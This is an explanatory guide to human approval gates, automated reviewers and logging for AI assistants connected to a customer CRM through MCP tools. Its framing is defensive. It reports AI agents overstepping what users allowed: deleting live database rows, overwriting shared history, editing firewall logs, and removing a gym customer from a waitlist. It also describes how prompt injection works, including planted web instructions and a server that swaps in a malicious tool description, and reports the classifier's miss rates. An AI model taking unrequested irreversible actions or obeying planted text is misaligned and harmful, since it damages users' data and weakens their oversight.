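During the web search, the model has no customer data and no tool for getting any, so the planted instruction can't make it send any. The model might still copy that instruction into the facts. If it does, the model in the second request may look up the customer, but it has no web tool to fetch the attacker's URL.

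| Request | Outsiders' text | Private data | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search and CRM together | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Web search only | Yes | No | Yes |
| CRM search only | Possibly, in the facts | Yes | No, if the application blocks untrusted links and images |

The order of the calls matters, and so does the context the application keeps between them. The API's previous_response_id parameter keeps an earlier exchange in the model's context. If a developer used it to follow the CRM search with another web search, the model would again have customer records and a way to send them out. The application should therefore start each web search in a new context.

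The split doesn't stop a web page from supplying false facts. It also wouldn't protect the CRM if the second request included update_contact or delete_contact, because planted text could then lead the model to change or delete records without web access. And it doesn't suit jobs that alternate between the web and private records.

### What Anthropic's automated reviewer sees

Fixed limits can't sort some calls, because whether they are harmful depends on what the employee asked for. An automated reviewer, such as the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode, is meant to sort these.

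According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, read-only tools and edits to files inside the project run without review by a classifier. The classifier reviews all other calls, including shell commands and calls to external tools such as MCP servers. It starts with a quick check, which is tuned to block uncertain calls but still allows most calls. If the check flags a call, the classifier reviews it again, this time with reasoning, before allowing or blocking it.

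The classifier receives the user's messages and the model's tool calls. Anthropic removes the model's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to approve a bad call, and removes tool results because attackers may have planted text in them. A separate check scans the results and warns the model if they seem to contain planted instructions.

Removing the results also hides useful facts from the classifier. If an employee asks the assistant to correct Dana Ruiz's number, the classifier would receive that request and an update to C-2093, but not the fact that the search had found two customers with that name. Anthropic acknowledges that if the user never named an item, the classifier can't tell whether the model found its identifier in a search or invented it. The prompt designed earlier, with "Also found" and each customer's city, gives an employee a better chance of noticing that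 the model chose the wrong customer.

When the classifier blocks a call, the model gets the reason and can try something safer or ask the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If it is running from a script with nobody to ask, it stops instead.

### Anthropic's results

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real, dangerous actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

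In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

In August, Anthropic published newer results. Besides the study in which paid testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did, it compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how harmful each action was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

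The difference is large, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they are weak evidence of how common such harm is overall.

Anthropic also worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, which added synthetic attacks to records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had shared some of them with Anthropic, but the classifier also caught about half of the previously missed attacks in a set that Anthropic had never seen. However, it missed about 2% of those it had caught before.

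Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection by running 72 scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the classifier helped, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average against the latest Claude models with permission checks bypassed. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the coding agent Codex, 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automated reviewer, Auto-review. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review.

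### Why an independent test found an 81% miss rate

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. In one, a user asks Claude to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system with similarly named jobs that must keep running. The other tasks involved deleting stored files and old code branches, and restarting services. The 81% is a share of unsafe actions, not of the 128 requests.

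| Actions that changed something | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 file edits that skipped it | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

Part of the gap between the 81% miss rate and Anthropic's 17% comes from the file edits, which auto mode allows by design. Without them, the miss rate falls to 70.3%. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of tasks. Anthropic used actions that had gone too far in everyday work, while Ji and colleagues put permitted and forbidden targets side by side and wrote requests that didn't clearly separate them. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing the two rates directly.

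One type of task, deleting stored files, also accounts for 78 of the 115 misses. Without it, the classifier still missed 37 of 58 unsafe actions, or 64%, so that task alone can't explain the high figure. Another model labelled the actions, and a person who checked 50 of them agreed with 44 of the labels. The test predates the improvements that Anthropic reported in August.

The middle row is the most relevant to a company's connectors because auto mode sends external tool calls to the classifier. The request "Remove the duplicate Dana Ruiz" closely resembles those in this test. The company shouldn't expect a 70% miss rate in ordinary work, but it has good reason to keep a person involved when a request could refer to more than one record.

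*Shall We Approve?* (October 2026), another independent comparison, found harm in 14.8% of 682 coding tasks with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval. The researchers used an OpenAI model as auto mode's classifier, so the result tests Anthropic's design more than its finished product. They also ran auto mode inside Claude Code but used a different agent program for the runs without approval, so the classifier may not explain the whole difference.

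Their own system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, then shows an automated reviewer what changed. With Caper, harm occurred in 6.7% of the same tasks. On a separate set of tasks whose danger lay inside a program, harm occurred in 7.8% with Caper and 62.7% with auto mode. Caper handles only shell commands, and it can't reverse a change on someone else's server. A company that runs its own CRM server could use a similar approach by having the server return a preview of each change for the reviewer to check.

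### What became the default in October 2026

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as a research preview and recommended using it in isolated environments. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Administrators on Enterprise plans would get an email before the default changed for their organisation.

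As of November, interactive Claude Code sessions start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Scripted runs, applications built with Anthropic's Agent SDK, and the configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start in manual mode.

The wider change matters for connectors because Claude can now do more with them in ordinary conversations. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) announced in September that everything Claude Cowork does would become available from any conversation, and that existing connectors would carry over. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork* page describes Claude taking "real actions" in connected tools. On a Team plan, an automated check may therefore decide whether to allow a CRM update that an employee previously had to approve.

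Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain what happens to connector tools that an administrator has set to "Needs approval". In Claude Code, a user's permission rules still apply before the classifier, except those broad enough to let almost any code run. But Hartherz warns that auto mode treats "Needs approval" as permission, so companies have reason to test this setting in each app. Blocking delete_contact altogether is safer because that makes the tool unavailable in every mode.

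Team administrators should check this now, and Enterprise administrators before the email arrives. In Claude Code, they can set a fixed starting mode for everyone with defaultMode or switch auto mode off with disableAutoMode. Anthropic says it used its findings to strengthen auto mode across its products, but its published results apply only to Claude Code and don't show how well the classifier judges a change to a customer record.

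OpenAI hasn't made a similar change to its API, which still requests approval for each remote tool call by default. Codex has an automated reviewer, but by default it reviews only requests that go beyond the workspace, according to *Shall We Approve?*.

A developer using the API can also have a second model answer the approval requests, but the company is then responsible for testing that model. If the second model gives no clear answer or is unavailable, the application should ask an employee or refuse the call.

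### Where a person's time is best spent

The case for automated review is strongest when it would replace an employee clicking through routine prompts, since both the paid testers and Hossain's volunteers let many bad calls through. A classifier doesn't tire, and it can also check calls that would otherwise run without review.

But most of the favourable evidence on auto mode comes from Anthropic, which sells the product and either ran or paid for the tests. The independent results are much less encouraging, though Ji's tasks were unusually hard and the ConLeash and Caper teams were both comparing auto mode with their own systems. Anthropic itself still advises personal review of high-stakes production changes, and in March it acknowledged that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who already reviewed every action carefully.

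For the support assistant, it makes sense to have an automated reviewer check the phone number updates that would otherwise run unchecked. An employee should still approve free-form emails and changes to email addresses. The reviewer could screen those calls too, but the employee would then see even fewer bad ones and might start to assume that every call reaching them was safe.

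## Keeping records, testing the gate and withdrawing access

An approval gate can stop working long after the company sets up and tests it. The AI vendor may change a default, a server's operator may rewrite a tool, or staff may get used to clicking "Allow". The company will notice only if it keeps its own records of what the assistant does.

### What to record for each call

This is a complete record of the change to Dana Ruiz's phone number, with shortened hashes:

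```json
{
  "call_id": "2026-12-03-0417",
  "user": "m.okafor",
  "user_request": "Dana Ruiz has a new phone number, 555-0142. Correct her record and send her a confirmation.",
  "host": "support-assistant 4.2",
  "model": "gpt-6.2-astra",
  "server": "crm",
  "token_id": "7f31",
  "tool": "update_contact",
  "definition_hash": "91c4...",
  "arguments": {
    "contact_id": "C-2093",
    "contact_name": "Dana Ruiz",
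    "old_phone": "555-0117",
    "new_phone": "555-0142"
  },
  "decision": {
    "outcome": "approved",
    "by": "person: m.okafor",
    "policy": "update_contact: ask, version 12",
    "prompt_shown": "2026-12-03T14:06:12Z",
    "answered": "2026-12-03T14:06:21Z"
  },
  "result": {
    "status": "ok",
    "fields_changed": ["phone"],
    "hash": "5be0..."
  }
}
```

A hash is a short value computed from a piece of data, and any change to the data produces a different hash. `definition_hash` identifies the version of the tool's description and schema that the model was using. The record has an identifier for the access token but not the token itself, because anyone who read the log could use a token stored there.

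The "by" field should distinguish a person from a fixed rule or an automated reviewer. The application should fill it in from the signed-in session in which someone clicked the button, so that automatic approvals can't be recorded as human ones. Refused calls and calls that ran without approval need records too.

Logging results takes more care, because a log that keeps everything get_contact returns becomes a second customer database. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP): Security Design Considerations*, the US National Security Agency (2026) recommends logging exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, hashes of results. An investigator can use a hash to confirm that two copies match, but not to find out what was in them. The company should also log which contacts and fields each call returned.

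The assistant must not be able to edit this log. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance by six national agencies, gives the example of an insider who asks a software update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

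OpenAI keeps a 30-day log of the data that the Responses API sends to MCP servers if the developer sets `store=true`, unless the organisation has Zero Data Retention. OpenAI suggests that companies also keep their own logs and review them periodically. Thirty days can be too short. Asana notified customers more than six weeks after it launched its faulty server, when a 30-day log would no longer have covered the first two weeks.

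A second log, kept by the CRM, also captures requests made outside the host. Every request made with the assistant's tokens should match a record in the host's log. If one doesn't, it bypassed the gate, as the thief's requests did in the Drift theft. A company that relies on an outside server should ask what the server's operator logs, since the National Security Agency says many MCP implementations record little or nothing.

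### When a server changes an approved tool

The host fetches tool definitions from the server at runtime, so the server's operator can change them at any time. A change may be an improvement, a mistake or an attack. The National Security Agency warns that a server the user already trusts can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without a new approval.

In one demonstration, researchers connected a malicious server to the same host as a trusted WhatsApp server. The malicious server's tool description was harmless at installation, so a review that day would have found nothing wrong. After the second use, the server switched to a description with instructions that led the host to expose the user's WhatsApp messages.

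To detect such a switch, the company can store a hash of each definition it has reviewed and compare it with what the server sends at the start of every session:

```python
def fingerprint(tool):
    text = json.dumps(tool, sort_keys=True)
    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest()

for tool in current_tools:
    if fingerprint(tool) != reviewed.get(tool["name"]):
        block_until_reviewed(tool["name"])
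```

The code also blocks new tools, because they have no stored hash. Even correcting a spelling mistake changes the hash, so the company should keep the full text of each definition and show the reviewer what changed.

The check must use the definitions the model receives, since a malicious server could send a clean copy to anyone who seems to be checking. The Responses API returns these definitions in an item called `mcp_list_tools`, but by the time the application sees that item, the model may already have called a tool that skips approval. The application can prevent this by requiring approval for every tool on every server in the first request of a conversation. It then compares the definitions and approves routine lookups itself, without asking the employee. If a hash doesn't match, it abandons the conversation, because the altered text is already in the model's context. OpenAI doesn't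 fetch the list again while that item stays in the context, so one check covers the whole conversation.

Comparing definitions can't reveal a change in a tool's behavior that leaves its definition the same, such as get_contact starting to send copies of records to a new address. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend allowing only approved versions of tools. This works for a server the company runs itself, but the operator of a remote server decides which version is running. The company can call the tool on a made-up customer each week and check for unexpected fields, but it still has to trust the operator about anything this test doesn't show.

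### Changes that should cancel standing permissions

A standing permission, such as an "always allow" setting or an entry in the list of tools that skip approval, lets later calls run without further approval. It should end when the facts that justified it change.

| Change | Permissions to cancel |
|---|---|
| A tool's definition | Those for that tool |
| The server's address, operator or owner | Those for every tool on the server |
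| The token's scopes or the account behind it | Those for every tool that uses the token |
| A new tool that can send data out | Those for lookups that were safe only because data couldn't leave |
| A new version of the host, or a new default mode | All of them, until the company has repeated the stub-server test |
| A new model | Those that rested on tests of the old model |

The new outbound tool is the easiest of these to overlook. If a developer gives the support assistant web search, the assistant can send customer data from get_contact out in a URL, even though nobody has changed the settings for get_contact.

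In a similar scenario from the six-agency guidance, an agent sorts support tickets and looks up accounts. The company checks permissions only when the agent starts, and an attacker who has taken over a scheduling component uses those old decisions to reach account functions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore advise checking identity and authorisation again for every request, which software can do without prompting anyone.

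### Four measures of a working gate

Each measure can mislead, so it helps to look at all four.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of calls gated | Calls held for a decision, divided by all calls | The host's log may leave out calls that bypassed the gate |
| Approval rate | Approved calls, divided by calls that a person decided | A high rate is normal if nearly all the calls are good |
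| Decision time | Median time from prompt to answer | An employee may leave a prompt open while doing something else |
| Catch rate | Planted bad calls refused, divided by those shown | A small number of tests proves little |

Changes in these figures are often more informative than the figures themselves. If staff normally review 50 of the assistant's 500 daily calls and the number drops to 20 with no change in policy or workload, someone may have clicked "always allow", or a new version of the host may have stopped prompting for approval. The company should also look at the fastest decision times, because an employee who approves a 200-word email in two seconds hasn't read it.

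The company can measure how often staff stop a bad call only by planting some. Its application shows a normal approval prompt for a call the model didn't write, such as a change to the record for Dana Ruiz in Tampa when the employee asked about the Dana Ruiz in Denver. Whatever the employee clicks, the application sends nothing to the CRM and then explains that the prompt was a test. With the Responses API, a planted prompt has no matching approval request, so there is no held call that a programming mistake could release. The log has to mark these tests so that they don't distort the other measures.

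A company can also place canaries, which are decoys that reveal access beyond the intended limits. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the US agencies' October guidance on AI incidents suggests this. In the CRM, a canary could be an invented customer that no real request would involve. A broad search might turn up that customer by accident, but the lookup could also come from planted text or a stolen token.

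### How little ten planted calls prove

Suppose the support team sees ten planted calls and refuses eight. The observed catch rate is 80%, but the true rate could be very different. If each decision is independent and the true rate is p, the chance of catching exactly k out of ten is:

C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k)

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k calls from ten. A team that catches only half of all bad calls would still catch eight or more of the ten about 5% of the time. A team that catches 95% would catch eight or fewer about 9% of the time. The exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 44% to 97%.

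Even a perfect score leaves a lot of doubt, since a team with a true catch rate of 75% would catch all ten about 6% of the time. A very bad score is more useful because if staff catch only two of the ten, the interval is about 3% to 56%, and the company knows it has a problem.

If staff catch 80 of 100 planted calls, the interval narrows to 71–87%. But if they review 50 calls a day and one in 200 is planted, 100 tests take 400 working days. The company could plant calls more often, but people catch more bad calls when bad calls are common, so the result would overstate the team's performance in ordinary work. Ten planted calls split among several employees are too few to identify a careless one, so the company shouldn't use them to rank staff.

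### What to do after a suspected leak

Suppose the CRM's log shows 3,000 contact lookups overnight with an employee's token, and the host has no record of them. The company should act in this order:

1. Revoke the tokens, including any refresh tokens, at the service that issued them, in this case the CRM or the identity provider.
2. Disable the connector in the AI product so that nobody reconnects it and creates new tokens. Disabling is better than deleting, which may erase settings or history that investigators need.
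3. Preserve the logs from the host, the gateway, the server, the CRM and the AI vendor. Anything in OpenAI's 30-day log needs exporting before it expires.
4. Trace what was read and sent, starting with the token's first suspicious use.

Disconnecting the AI product isn't enough to withdraw access, because the product may delete its copy of the token without revoking the token in the CRM. The CRM will then keep accepting the token from anyone who has another copy. MCP servers rely on bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, and the National Security Agency points out that the protocol doesn't specify how to revoke them.

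A success message doesn't prove that revocation worked. Under RFC 7009, the OAuth standard for revocation, a service also reports success when it doesn't recognise the token. Some services also keep accepting an access token until it expires. The company should therefore try a harmless lookup with the old token and confirm that the CRM refuses it. If an attacker may control the employee's account, as in the Vercel attack, the company also has to end the account's sessions and reset its credentials.

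NIST, the US standards institute, points to methods such as Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession for limiting the damage from the next token theft. This method ties a token to a secret key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. It works only if the service supports it.

To trace the data, investigators list every contact and field the token was used to read, then look for ways the data could have left. The overnight lookups returned data directly to whoever held the token. If the leak came through the assistant instead, investigators must check its emails, the arguments it sent to outside servers, and the links and images in its answers. They must also search the exposed records for passwords and keys, and replace any they find. The lawyers on Mondaq note that copies in the AI vendor's chat history complicate this work.

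The EU's General Data Protection Regulation normally requires the company to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Few companies could do all this in three days without practice, and NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends drills. Before anyone turns the assistant back on, the company should check that its logging, network limits and shutdown controls work. The Vanguard USA reports that the same document includes this step.

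### What the law requires and what agencies advise

As of December 2026, neither the EU AI Act nor the main official guidance on AI agents requires a person to approve every tool call. The Act is binding, but its rules on human oversight and logging cover only "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for purposes listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, and AI used as a safety component in products covered by EU safety law.

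Those rules don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained people. Neither article requires a decision before each action. The Act's closest requirement is that two people must normally confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. High-risk systems must also record events automatically. Their providers and the organisations using them must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months, so OpenAI's 30 days wouldn't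 be enough.

A support assistant that looks up orders and corrects phone numbers probably isn't high-risk. It could become high-risk if the company also used it to assess customers' creditworthiness or evaluate its own staff.

The other texts are advice:

| Source | On human approval | On records |
|---|---|---|
| Six-agency guidance, May 2026 | Required before high-impact actions | Comprehensive logs that agents can't write to |
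| National Security Agency on MCP, May 2026 | Warns that trusted servers can change without new consent | Every tool call, with exact parameters |
| NIST's identity tenets, October 2026 | Bring people in when the stakes rise | A tamper-evident trail |
| NIST, NSA and CISA on incidents, October 2026 | Focuses on containment and shutdown | Collect and keep evidence |
| OWASP on language model applications, 2025 | Recommended before high-impact actions | Log and monitor what tools do |

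OWASP is a non-profit foundation that publishes guidance on software security. The summary of NIST's principles comes from Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, which adds that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet all ten. NIST also plans detailed security controls for AI agents, but in October its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* listed none as published. The title follows a September executive order that requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

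The October incident guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that this excludes actions caused by prompt injection, because they count as instructed by the attacker. A support team that copied the definition into its own incident plan would therefore leave out prompt injection, one of its main risks.

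The six-agency guidance is the most specific about approval. It lists resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records as examples of actions that need a checkpoint. It also says that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when a person must approve. Under this advice, a company can still use a separate automated reviewer, but the company itself should write the rule for which calls go to a person.

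A case from August shows why reversibility matters. An AI assistant altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't explicitly approved this and the agent couldn't reverse it, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026). A company that gates only obviously serious actions could have let the same call through, because a waiting list doesn't seem like a critical record.

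The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An assistant that reads customer records and sends email arguably goes beyond that, even with every gate in place. A company that decides to run one anyway should record who accepted the risk and why.
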